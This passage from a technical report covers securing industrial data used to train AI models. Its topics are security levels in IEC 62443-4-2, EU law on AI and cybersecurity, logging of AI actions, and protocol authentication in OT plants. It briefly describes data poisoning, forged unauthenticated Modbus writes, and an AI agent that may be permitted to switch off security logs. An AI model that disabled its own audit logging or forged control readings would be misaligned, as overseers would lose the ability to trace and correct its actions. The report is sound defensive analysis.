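Integrity checks and authentication would each block some routes into a training set, but only in plants where the equipment supports them and staff have switched them on. Technical standards describe what equipment must be able to do, and they are voluntary until a contract or law refers to them. Government guidance on AI in plants is advisory. The relevant EU laws are binding, but each covers particular products and purposes, and legislators moved several of their dates in 2026.

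### Requirements for industrial components

The IEC 62443 series is the main international set of standards for industrial security. Part 4-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), covers individual components, such as a PLC, a sensor, a network switch or historian software. Its requirements fall under seven headings, including authentication, use control and system integrity.

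Each heading has four security levels (SLs), defined by the attacker a component should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 assumes an attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 assumes the same means and knowledge, with extensive resources and high motivation. A PLC can reach level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for authentication, so a buyer has to check both. The levels describe the protection a component can provide, and the plant still has to configure it.

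The table follows the wording of CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment that adds criteria for evaluators. "CR" stands for component requirement. The 2019 edition has the same steps between levels for the nine requirements shown.

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds | Level 4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR 1.1 Identifying people | Identify and authenticate users; shared accounts allowed | A unique identity for each person | Multifactor authentication | – |
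| CR 1.2 Identifying software and devices | – | Authentication in both directions | A unique identity for each program or device | – |
| CR 2.1 Authorisation | Enforce permissions for people | Permissions for software and devices; least privilege; roles | Temporary override by a supervisor | Dual approval for actions with serious impact |
| CR 2.8 Auditable events | Log security events with time, source and result | – | – | – |
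| CR 2.11 Timestamps | Record the time or order of events | Synchronise with an external clock | – | Detect tampering with the synchronisation |
| CR 2.12 Non-repudiation | Determine whether a given person took an action | – | – | The same for software and devices |
| CR 3.1 Integrity of communication | Check the integrity of transmitted data | Verify the authenticity of received data | – | – |
| CR 3.4 Integrity of software and information | Check stored software, settings and other information | Verify their authenticity | Notify someone automatically of unauthorised changes | – |
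| CR 3.9 Protection of audit records | – | Prevent unauthorised access, change and deletion | – | Store records on write-once media |

Level 1 gives training data little protection. A PLC at that level need not authenticate the software and devices that connect to it, so a laptop imitating the level sensor could send it false readings. For stored information, the draft lists checksums as an option alongside hashes and signatures, although a skilled attacker can forge a checksum. From level 2, components must verify the authenticity of the data they receive, which should block the laptop's false readings.

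Level 2 is less certain to protect old readings in the historian. CR 3.4 applies to information "with integrity requirements", and the draft recommends that the supplier list the information that needs checks and justify leaving out the rest. A historian's supplier could list the program files and settings but not the measurements. A plant that trains models on those measurements should ask to see the list.

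Suppliers also have some flexibility in how they meet the requirements. A component may rely on "supporting measures" in its surroundings if the supplier documents them. For example, a separate gateway could authenticate traffic for an old PLC. Where protecting transmitted data is impractical, the draft's guidance allows people to explicitly accept the extra risk.

Of the requirements, dual approval best fits a learning system that influences a process. The draft's example is a change to the setpoint of a critical industrial process. In the water plant, an operator would have to approve the model's request for a chlorine dose of 2.9 milligrams per litre before the PLC acted on it. But the requirement begins only at level 4, and it does not specify that both approvers must be people. According to the draft, plants also do not typically use dual approval for emergency shutdowns, where a delay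 could hurt someone.

The standard also requires, in CR 3.6 and at every level, that a controller be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state when an attack leaves it without trustworthy readings. The options include switching the outputs off, holding the last good value and moving to a preset value.

### How the non-repudiation requirement treats software

At levels 1 to 3, CR 2.12, the non-repudiation requirement, covers only human users. A component with an interface for them must be able to determine whether a given person took a particular action. Level 4 extends the requirement to software processes and devices. A learning system is a software process, so below level 4 CR 2.12 does not require a component to be able to attribute actions to a learning system.

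Other requirements narrow this gap. Every audit record must give a source, which can be a device, a software process or a user account, and components must authenticate software from level 2. What the water plant could know about the disputed dosing request at 02:14 depends on the PLC's level, assuming the same level under every heading:

- At level 1, the PLC's log names a source, but the PLC may never have verified it.
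- At level 2, the PLC has authenticated the sender, but several programs may share one identity.
- At level 3, the sender has a unique identity, so the log should point to the model server and nothing else.
- At level 4, the PLC must be able to determine whether the model server took the action.

A plant with level 3 components can therefore probably trace its model's requests, provided the supplier treats a setpoint change as an event to log. The list of events includes "control system events" and configuration changes but does not define either further.

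To pass level 4, a component has to identify each user who takes an action, and an ordinary log entry can do that. The draft mentions digital signatures and message receipts as possible techniques but does not require them. Even level 4 therefore does not guarantee non-repudiation in the sense of evidence that convinces an outsider, because the company that supplied the model could still object that the plant's own staff administer the log.

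The rules for identifying people are inconsistent too. At level 1, CR 1.1 allows shared accounts, while CR 2.12 requires the component to identify each person who takes an action. A control room with one login per shift can meet CR 1.1 but not CR 2.12.

### The draft amendment and its logging opt-out

CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology, is amending Part 4-2 so that suppliers can use it to show compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most industrial hardware and software that connects to a network. The draft of February 2026 does not change the levels of CR 2.12.

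The draft improves logging in one respect. It would require components to record when someone reads, creates, modifies or deletes data, and when someone imports or exports data on removable media. The 2019 edition lists neither category. The logs would then show when someone edited old chlorine readings or copied a training set to a memory stick.

But the draft also adds a requirement, at every level, that a component let an authorised user switch off security logging, completely or for selected events. This follows the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to record relevant internal activity and to give the user a way to opt out. The opt-out is reasonable for someone who does not want a household device to record everything they do, but in a plant, an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password could use it to switch off the log and then change the data.

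Components must log configuration changes, so switching off the log should leave a final entry, but this is not explicit in the draft. The draft also does not limit the opt-out to people. Elsewhere it uses "users" for humans, software processes and devices, so an AI agent with administrator rights might be allowed to switch off the log. Plants can deal with this themselves by denying every ordinary account permission to switch off the log and by sending log entries to a second system as they are created.

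From level 2, CR 2.1 requires a component to check the permissions of software and devices, but the matching acceptance criterion for evaluators mentions only human users. An evaluator who followed it literally could pass a PLC that lets any authenticated program change any setpoint. This looks like a drafting error, and CENELEC could still correct it.

An annex to the draft links its clauses to the Cyber Resilience Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the finished standard, a product that meets the listed clauses will have a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities will assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The list omits CR 2.12 on non-repudiation and CR 3.9 on the protection of audit records, so a supplier could apparently skip both and still have the full presumption.

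The amendment is late. In September 2025, the CEN-CENELEC webinar *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025) gave October 2026 as the publication date. A catalogue entry for the IEC standard now lists the amendment as unpublished, with a publication date of 8 August 2027, and shows that the formal comment period ended on 5 June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, began its national project for the amendment on 17 July. The European Commission has circulated a draft change to its request for standards under the Act, with comments due by 3 August. If the August 2027 date holds, suppliers will have about four months between publication and the start of the Act's main obligations. Until the amendment is published, the 2019 edition, which does not include the opt-out, remains current.

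### Guidance on AI in operational technology

The IEC standard treats a learning system like any other program. The voluntary guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC jointly published in December 2025 deals specifically with AI and is written for plant owners rather than their suppliers.

The guidance on logs is stricter than the standard. It says that the AI should have its own identity in the logs, and that investigators should be able to use them to track its decisions for compliance and forensic analysis. This advice applies regardless of security level. A plant with level 3 components can follow it by giving the model server its own account, but a plant with level 2 components may have to ask the supplier whether programs can have separate identities.

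The agencies illustrate the advice with a maintenance model that reads plant data and recommends when to stop equipment. Its audit trail holds all operating data of the AI system, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. Storing this much is practical for a model that works on numbers. At the water plant, a complete record of the dosing model's inputs would take roughly 6 gigabytes a year. The maintenance model is an easy case, though, because it cannot change anything. For AI that updates control logic, the guidance recommends points at which a person steps in. Safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state can trigger this intervention.

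Other advice is that owners should know where training data are stored, keep them under the organisation's control, and manage who can view or modify them. Owners should also know how AI vendors access the data, especially from abroad or through a cloud service. Otherwise short-lived measurements may persist in a model in statistical form, so they are worth protecting even after the plant has deleted the originals.

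Contracts are the main way for a plant to enforce any of this. The agencies suggest that owners require vendors to:

- explain which AI features a product contains and where its models came from
- disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- let the operator disable AI features
- state whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

The agencies also want plants to set thresholds below which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to add AI system failure to their incident plans.

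They acknowledge that a reliable audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce even where regulators require one, and that the international technical standards for AI mostly assume office systems. In the meantime, they refer readers to three documents from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

### ETSI's requirements for AI and its data

Of the three ETSI documents, only the technical specification TS 104 223 contains requirements. It sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal, and it assigns duties to developers, operators and the people responsible for data. ETSI has since reissued it as a European Standard, EN 304 223, but compliance is voluntary.

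Developers must keep an audit trail of the system, including its models, data sets and prompts, and document the sources of training data. When they share model components, they must release cryptographic hashes so that recipients can check them. If the supplier of the water plant's dosing model publishes the hash on a separate channel, the plant can detect whether someone swapped the file in transit.

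For training data from public sources, developers must record at least where each item came from and when they obtained it. The specification explains that people tend to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. With these records, a developer who hears of a poisoned website can check whether its pages are in the training set. This detailed duty covers only public data, while a plant's own measurements fall under the general duty to document sources. A record of which PLC sent each reading, and when, would be just as useful after an intrusion.

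Operators must log the actions of an AI system and its users. They should also analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of poisoning. An AI system that interacts with other systems should have only the permissions it needs.

The other two documents are technical reports, which ETSI uses to inform, not to set requirements. TR 104 128 explains how to apply the specification. TR 104 048 surveys how AI developers obtain data and how they can preserve its integrity in the process. ETSI thus sets requirements for AI systems but offers only information on the data supply chain itself.

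### What EU law requires, and from when

Three EU laws make some of these recommendations mandatory for products and systems on the EU market, wherever the maker is based.

| Law and scope | Who has duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: products with a data connection | Mainly manufacturers | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the main requirements |
| Machinery Regulation: machines and their safety components | Mainly manufacturers | 20 January 2027 |
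| AI Act: safety components in critical infrastructure, including water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Providers and users of the AI system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: safety-related AI in other regulated products | Providers and users of the AI system | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation: additional requirements for high-risk AI | Mainly manufacturers | By 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers to manage the origin and collection of training data, as well as steps such as labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can recognise risky situations and monitor how it operates. Article 15 requires appropriate levels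 of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs, which the water plant faces at every retraining.

These articles set goals and leave the methods open. Article 10 does not mention hashes, signatures or authenticated sources. Article 12 specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, so an industrial system could comply with a log that anyone with administrator rights can edit.

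Harmonised standards are meant to specify the methods, but most have not been published. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Partly because of this delay, the EU used an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the high-risk rules by 16 months for critical infrastructure and by a year for regulated products.

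The omnibus also narrowed the group of systems that count as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the rules apply only to safety components. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for "performance optimisation", automation or convenience do not qualify.

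The classification of the dosing model therefore depends heavily on how its supplier describes it. If the stated purpose is to keep chlorine within safe limits, Articles 10, 12 and 15 will probably apply from December 2027. If the purpose is to save chemicals, they probably will not, even if the software and the pump are identical. Suppliers have a reason to prefer the second description, but it may not always exempt the model, because the original 2024 definition also included components whose failure endangers people, and a recital only guides the interpretation of a law.

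The 2024 Act gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component. It excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so an anomaly detector sold only to catch attackers would fall outside the high-risk rules, even though poisoning is a proven threat to such detectors. The Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, includes the same exemption.

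EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation has become the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that stops a press when a hand comes too close. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules, including those on data, logs and cybersecurity. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for such AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, though only the one on quality management exists so far.

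*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not, and keep a tracing log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year.

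These are the most specific logging duties in the three laws, but the logs serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. The regulation does not entitle a machine's owner to see them in a dispute with the supplier. For about 18 months after January 2027, safety-related AI in machines will have to meet these rules, but no EU requirement will cover the quality of its training data.

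The Cyber Resilience Act covers the widest range of equipment. Products must protect stored and transmitted data, commands, programs and settings against changes the user did not authorise, and report corruption. They must also control access, for example through authentication, and record relevant internal activity. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, and give a first warning within 24 hours.

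A product can fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements then also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, if the manufacturer's declaration shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 demands. This condition matters because the Cyber Resilience Act's list of requirements does not mention data poisoning.

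### Conflicts and gaps

The clearest conflict is over logging. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic records for the life of a high-risk system, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires a way to switch off the recording of internal activity. These requirements are compatible if the AI system and the device keep separate logs. But if a small model runs inside a PLC and shares its log, the opt-out could disable records that the AI Act requires. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to offer the opt-out but does not require anyone to use it, so a plant with duties under the AI Act should keep logging on.

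Retention periods also differ. Under the AI Act, providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires one year for safety decisions and five for software versions. The Commission will have to reconcile these periods when it carries the AI Act's rules over to machinery. Six months is short for a plant that retrains every month, because a poisoned record from January could still affect the model in December, after the log of who entered it has been deleted. It would be safer to keep action logs for as long as any model trained on data from the same period remains in use.

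The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products made available on the market, so models that plants build for themselves are largely outside it. If the water plant's engineers write their own dosing model and never sell it, the Act does not cover the model, although it does cover a new PLC that receives the requests. The AI Act covers systems that an organisation develops for its own use, but only if they are high-risk. A home-made model for saving chemicals may therefore fall under neither law. Water and energy companies also have general duties to manage cyber risk under the EU's NIS 2 Directive, but the directive sets no specific requirements for training data or for logs of an AI system's actions.

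The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts old equipment from most of its requirements. The main ones apply to a product already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A PLC from 2012 can therefore keep accepting unauthenticated requests for as long as it is in service. Industrial components last so long that many plants will feed data from exempt equipment into new models well into the 2030s.

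None of the three laws expressly requires a digital signature on training data or on a learning system's request for action. A plant that wants evidence strong enough to counter a supplier's denial has to specify it in the contract, and may have to pay for level 4 components or add its own signing software. The laws also do little about false readings from a genuine sensor. Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest because it requires data to be as free of errors as possible. A provider could meet every other requirement in this area even if its authenticated, unaltered and fully logged record showed the wrong chlorine level.

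## Authenticating devices and protecting measurements in transit

Components at security level 2 and above must authenticate the devices that connect to them (CR 1.2) and verify the authenticity of the data they receive (CR 3.1). Whether a plant benefits depends on its protocols, the rules and message formats that devices use to exchange data. Many older protocols cannot verify who sent a message.

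### Why Modbus accepts any sender

Modbus dates from 1979 and is still widely used. *Evolving the Digital Industrial Infrastructure for Production* (2023) explains that its designers intended it for isolated networks and included no security mechanisms. In the version for Ethernet networks, a request to change one value in a PLC is 12 bytes long. It contains transaction and protocol numbers, a length, the receiving device's address, a code for "write", the place to write to and the new value, but nothing that identifies the sender. A PLC that uses plain Modbus therefore acts on any well-formed request that reaches it. Someone with a laptop on the water plant's network could change the chlorine setpoint with a single message, or answer the historian's queries with invented readings.

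Some newer protocols have the same weakness because their designers wanted speed. Electrical substations use GOOSE messages to trip circuit breakers within about 4 milliseconds, and GOOSE saves time by skipping the usual connection set-up. According to *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), any device on the same network segment can replay or fabricate these messages.

Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, according to CISA guidance from February 2026, quoted by MeriTalk. The agency interviewed owners and operators to find out why plants rarely use them, as WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) describes. Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) lists cost, complexity and operational risk, all of which fall on the operator. Help Net Security's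 *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* adds the fear of losing availability. These reasons are understandable, since the water plant would have to replace or update its controllers during an outage and then manage certificates for years, with no change to its water in normal operation.

### A secured OPC UA connection, step by step

OPC UA, released in 2008, is the best-known industrial protocol with security built in. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2020) outlines how two devices connect. Suppose the water plant's historian connects to the dosing PLC to collect readings, and both use one of the common security policies based on RSA, a widely used type of public-key cryptography.

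1. The historian asks the PLC for its endpoints, the connection options it offers. Each endpoint comes with a security mode, a policy (a set of algorithms and key lengths) and the accepted ways to log in. The PLC also sends its certificate. Nothing protects this exchange yet.
2. The historian looks for the PLC's certificate, or the authority that signed it, on its trust list, a local list of certificates and authorities it accepts. It also checks whether the certificate has expired or the authority has revoked it.
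3. The historian sends its own certificate and a fresh random number. It signs this message with its private key and encrypts it with the PLC's public key. The PLC checks the historian's certificate against its own trust list and replies in the same way with a second random number.
4. Both sides derive the same secret keys from the two random numbers. A stranger who has merely copied the PLC's certificate can't decrypt the first number, and so can't derive the keys.
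5. Every later message carries a sequence number and a MAC. In the mode called Sign, the content stays readable. In SignAndEncrypt, the sender also encrypts it.
6. The historian logs in with a password, a certificate or a token, or anonymously if the PLC allows that. The PLC can then set permissions for each variable.

A third mode, None, turns off message protection. An intruder who intercepts the first step could delete the secure endpoints from the list, so the plant should set the historian to refuse None whatever the PLC seems to offer.

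The name of the Sign mode is misleading. Under a common policy described in *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026), the mode produces an HMAC-SHA256 value, a MAC computed with a shared key. Only the opening messages carry digital signatures, so the protected readings do not prove their origin to an outsider.

Sign mode is enough to protect training data from changes in transit, since chlorine levels don't need to be kept secret. Industrial News reports that CISA also ranks message signing ahead of encryption.

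### What internet-wide scans found

Buying equipment with OPC UA does not guarantee any of this protection. Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned the internet for OPC UA servers every week from February to August 2020. In the last scan they found 1,114 servers, 92% of which had a deficient configuration. The researchers could access 493 of the servers without a login. A third of those allowed anonymous changes to more than a tenth of their variables, which had names such as "rSetFillLevel". Even among the 564 servers that offered a recommended security policy, 409 used certificates with an older hash function or a shorter key than the policy requires.

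The newest figures come from Pinto's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight that covers June 2024 to June 2025.

| | August 2020 | June 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers found | 1,114 | 14,220 |
| Offer anonymous access | 50% | 52% |
| Offer only the mode None | 24% | 29% |
| Offer only outdated policies or none | 49% | 74% |

The last two percentages for 2024–2025 refer to the 11,206 servers that reported their settings.

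The last row may not show a real decline. Dahlmanns and colleagues left out discovery servers, which only list other servers and made up 42% of the hosts in their final scan, whereas Pinto mentions no such step. Pinto also counted every device seen over a year, and some of these were surely honeypots, which are decoys researchers set up to attract attackers. SecurityWeek reports estimates that honeypots make up 15% to 25% of industrial systems on the internet. Yaben Lopezosa (2026) attributes about a fifth of published scan results to noise in *Identifying systemic cyber-security weaknesses in Internet-facing OT and consumer IoT networks*.

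The scan found that 80% of the devices that reported their settings would accept an unprotected connection. Pinto's summary also overstates this result, describing 80% of the devices as transmitting data in plaintext.

The scans cover only servers open to the internet, not those inside plant networks. The exposed servers are probably less secure than average, because a careful operator would not expose a server this way. Still, the scans show that "supports OPC UA" in a data sheet is little evidence that anyone authenticates the readings. An engineer has to check the mode, policy and trust list on the device itself.

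### How a device gets and keeps its identity

One certificate in the 2020 scans appeared on 385 hosts in 24 separately run networks. Anyone who extracted the private key from one of these devices could impersonate all the others. The manufacturer blamed distributors and operators for ignoring the manual, and sent its customers a warning in June. The number of devices sharing a certificate still rose from 263 in February to 387 in August, apparently because a distributor set up new devices by copying old ones.

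Each device should get its own key at manufacture. Ideally, a security chip in the device generates the key pair, so that the private key never exists anywhere else, and the manufacturer signs a certificate containing the serial number. For small radio sensors, Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, suggest that the factory install a secret key for MACs. This is cheaper, but whoever holds the factory's list of keys can imitate every sensor on it. Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication*, avoid the list by hashing each device's name together with one master secret, but anyone who steals that secret can imitate every device.

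The manufacturer's certificate can show that a PLC is a genuine product with a certain serial number, but not that it belongs in this plant. The plant establishes this through enrolment, in which an engineer checks the serial number against the purchase records, the PLC generates a second key pair, and the plant's own certification authority issues a certificate identifying the device as, for example, "dosing PLC, outlet". The other devices then need only the plant's authority on their trust lists. In the 2020 scans, 99% of the certificates were self-signed. When devices use self-signed certificates, staff must copy each new device's certificate to every device that communicates with it.

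Security chips also protect against rollback, in which a device restarts from an old saved state. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Raspberry Pi 5 single-board computers running OpenPLC, an open-source controller program. In 150 trials without hardware protection, the devices reused 19,200 message sequence numbers, which could hide missing reports. A counter in a trusted platform module, a common type of security chip, exposed all 150 rollbacks and prevented any reuse. Such a chip stops a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the PLC's software can still use the key to authenticate false readings.

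Certificates expire, and forgetting to renew one can cut off readings. A January 2025 buying guide on the website of IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime reports, recommends certificates that "fail loudly" while making allowance for critical processes. At the water plant, an expired certificate could trigger an alarm and mark the affected rows in the historian as unauthenticated, while the PLC keeps dosing based on its own probe. Operators can also adopt stronger algorithms when they renew certificates, but often do not. Of the 84 renewals that Dahlmanns and colleagues observed, seven replaced the outdated hash function SHA-1 and one reintroduced it.

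A plant revokes keys it can no longer trust, such as those in a stolen or resold controller. The certification authority publishes a list of revoked certificates, and every device has to obtain the current list, which is hard on an isolated network. Revocation takes little computing time. When Das and colleagues revoked one of 10,000 identities, the others kept working, and computing new keys for all 10,000 took about a third of a second. The plant should also record when it lost control of the key, so that engineers can exclude later readings from the training set.

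### Secured versions of other protocols

Several older protocols have official security extensions. *Missed Opportunities* (2022), an internet-wide study of industrial protocols that can use TLS, lists the specifications for two of them, Modbus/TCP Security and CIP Security.

| Protocol | Secured version | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus over Ethernet | Modbus/TCP Security | The connection, through TLS with certificates on both sides |
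| EtherNet/IP, common in factories | CIP Security | The connection, through TLS or its variant for single messages |
| MQTT, common for collecting sensor data | MQTT over TLS | Each connection to the central server that distributes the messages |
| GOOSE and sampled values in substations | IEC 62351-6 | Each message, through a MAC |

TLS does not guarantee security. *Evolving the Digital Industrial Infrastructure for Production* cites a finding that 42% of internet-facing industrial systems with TLS had security deficits.

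The substation standard works differently because one device sends the same message to many others. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) describes how the sender computes a MAC with a key that the whole group shares, then appends the MAC to the message along with the key's identifier and a value that makes each computation unique. A central server authenticates each device before giving it the group key. This stops outsiders from forging messages, but any member of the group can still impersonate another. Digital signatures would remove that weakness, and the first edition of the standard recommended them.

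### Computing time against millisecond deadlines

That first edition, from 2007, recommended RSA signatures, which take several milliseconds each to verify. Substation protection has a limit of 3 milliseconds, and a common stream of current and voltage samples carries a message every 0.25 milliseconds. According to Hussain and colleagues, the 2020 edition switched to MACs for this reason.

The table includes two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, that NIST standardised in 2024 to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The measurements in the first two rows come from Hussain and colleagues, those in the next three from Das and colleagues, and those in the last from *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam, 2026).

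| Hardware | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | MAC (HMAC-SHA256) on a 120-byte message | 0.010 ms |
| Raspberry Pi | MAC (AES-GMAC) on the same message | 0.005 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | MAC (HMAC-SHA256) on an 83-byte report | 0.002 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | ML-DSA-65 signature | 0.25 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | SLH-DSA-128f signature | 31.5 ms |
| Microcontroller costing about a dollar | ML-DSA-44 signature | 183 ms on average, 1,157 ms at worst |

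MACs are fast enough for most control traffic. Das and colleagues ran 210,000 control cycles of 10 milliseconds, some with a MAC in every cycle and some with signatures computed in the background, and no cycle missed its deadline. In the substation tests, preparing and sending a complete message took 0.072 milliseconds, which was fast enough for seven of the eight standard message rates. The eighth, 96,000 messages a second, allows only about 0.010 milliseconds per message. The fastest MAC algorithm would fit even at that rate, since it needed only about 0.0005 milliseconds.

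These boards are modern and much faster than many controllers in service. The microcontroller may be a better guide to a small sensor's performance. Its signing time also varies, because ML-DSA generates a candidate signature, checks it and starts again if the check fails. ML-DSA-44 needs about four attempts on average, but there is no upper limit. When Chhetri and colleagues timed 10,000 signatures, one in a hundred took more than half a second. An engineer cannot set a reliable deadline for signing, so it belongs outside the control loop.

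*Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (2023) suggests speeding up authentication by exploiting the limited variation in control messages. Speed also depends on the software library. On the same Raspberry Pi, one library took 0.25 milliseconds for an ML-DSA-65 signature and another took 1.5 milliseconds.

The bytes added to each message can slow or limit a network more than the computation does. Beuster and colleagues connected a wireless sensor through a gateway to a PLC. The average delay between gateway and PLC was about 4 milliseconds over Ethernet with or without cryptography, while over a private 5G network cryptography raised it from 27 to 31 milliseconds. On the sensor's own radio link, the safety protocol's extra data cut the number of devices that could share a channel from eight to four, and a MAC of only 4 bytes cut it to two.

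### What signatures add to the plant's data

Signing every reading separately would add about 66 megabytes a day to the water plant's 16.6 megabytes of data, even with 64-byte signatures. If the PLC instead collects readings for a minute and signs the batch, it makes 1,440 signatures a day and adds only 92 kilobytes.

| Signature scheme | Bytes per signature | Every reading signed | One batch a minute |
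|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (ECDSA P-256) | 64 | 66 MB a day | 92 kB a day |
| FN-DSA-512 | up to 752 | 780 MB a day | 1.1 MB a day |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2.5 GB a day | 3.5 MB a day |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 8.1 GB a day | 11.3 MB a day |

When readings are signed in batches, even the largest post-quantum signatures add less data than the readings themselves. Das and colleagues measured a similar saving in computing time, which fell by a factor of 90 per report when they used one ML-DSA signature for every 4,096 reports.

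With batch signing, a reading can wait up to a minute for its signature, and anyone who wants to verify one reading needs all 720 in the batch. A MAC can protect the live readings in the meantime. If the PLC packs its 12 readings into one message a second, a 16-byte MAC on each message adds only 1.4 megabytes a day.

Signatures are harder to use over slow radio links, such as one connecting a plant to a level sensor at a remote reservoir by LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power radio system. Żarski and colleagues calculate that sending one ML-DSA-44 signature takes 3.6 hours at LoRaWAN's slowest European setting, where a device may transmit only 1% of the time. A chain of two certificates plus the signature that opens a connection takes about 9.9 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44, compared with 350 bytes for the elliptic-curve scheme. MACs with keys installed at manufacture are the sensible choice for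 such sensors, with the receiving station adding signatures.

### Factoring records and the remaining 1024-bit keys

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who factors that product can compute the private key. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

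Some industrial equipment still uses 1024-bit keys. *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2<sup>74</sup> secret keys. The usual formula gives about 75 bits for 896-bit keys and 80 for 1024-bit keys, so breaking a 1024-bit key should take about 2<sup>5</sup>, or roughly 30, times as much computation as breaking an 896-bit key. Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre processors. A 2048-bit key has a strength of about 112 bits, which makes it about 2<sup>32</sup>, or four billion, times as hard to break as a 1024-bit key.

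The two outdated RSA policies in OPC UA allow 1024-bit keys, while the recommended ones require at least 2048 bits. An OPC UA server sends its certificate, which contains its public key, to anyone who asks for its endpoints. An attacker could therefore factor the public key offline and use the resulting private key to impersonate the PLC.

Few attackers would spend that much on one dosing controller, especially if a PLC next to it accepts plain Modbus. They have more reason to attack a key that many devices depend on, such as a certification authority's key, a key that signs software updates or one that a distributor has copied to hundreds of devices. Plants should replace those keys first. They should also re-sign old archives that have 1024-bit signatures, using a stronger key, while they still have other reasons to trust the archives, because a valid signature is no longer good evidence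 once someone may have broken the key.

Longer RSA keys will not be enough against a large quantum computer. Żarski and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than a million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit key in under a week, and that fewer than half a million could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. Today's machines have at most a few thousand. MACs are much less exposed, but their keys often come from a public-key exchange. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) also describes this dependence. Controllers still in service when a large quantum computer arrives are at risk, as are archives that rely on old signatures. Such a computer could not alter readings that a plant has already received and checked.

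Some of the replacements are also still unsettled. The standard for FN-DSA, the most compact scheme due to be standardized, was unfinished at the end of September 2026. The designers of HAWK, another candidate, withdrew it in July after researchers published an attack. This uncertainty is another reason to buy controllers with replaceable signature algorithms.

### What a gateway leaves unprotected

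Plants that cannot replace old controllers often put a gateway in front of them. It collects readings through the old protocol and passes them on through a secure one. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) uses an OPC UA server for this purpose.

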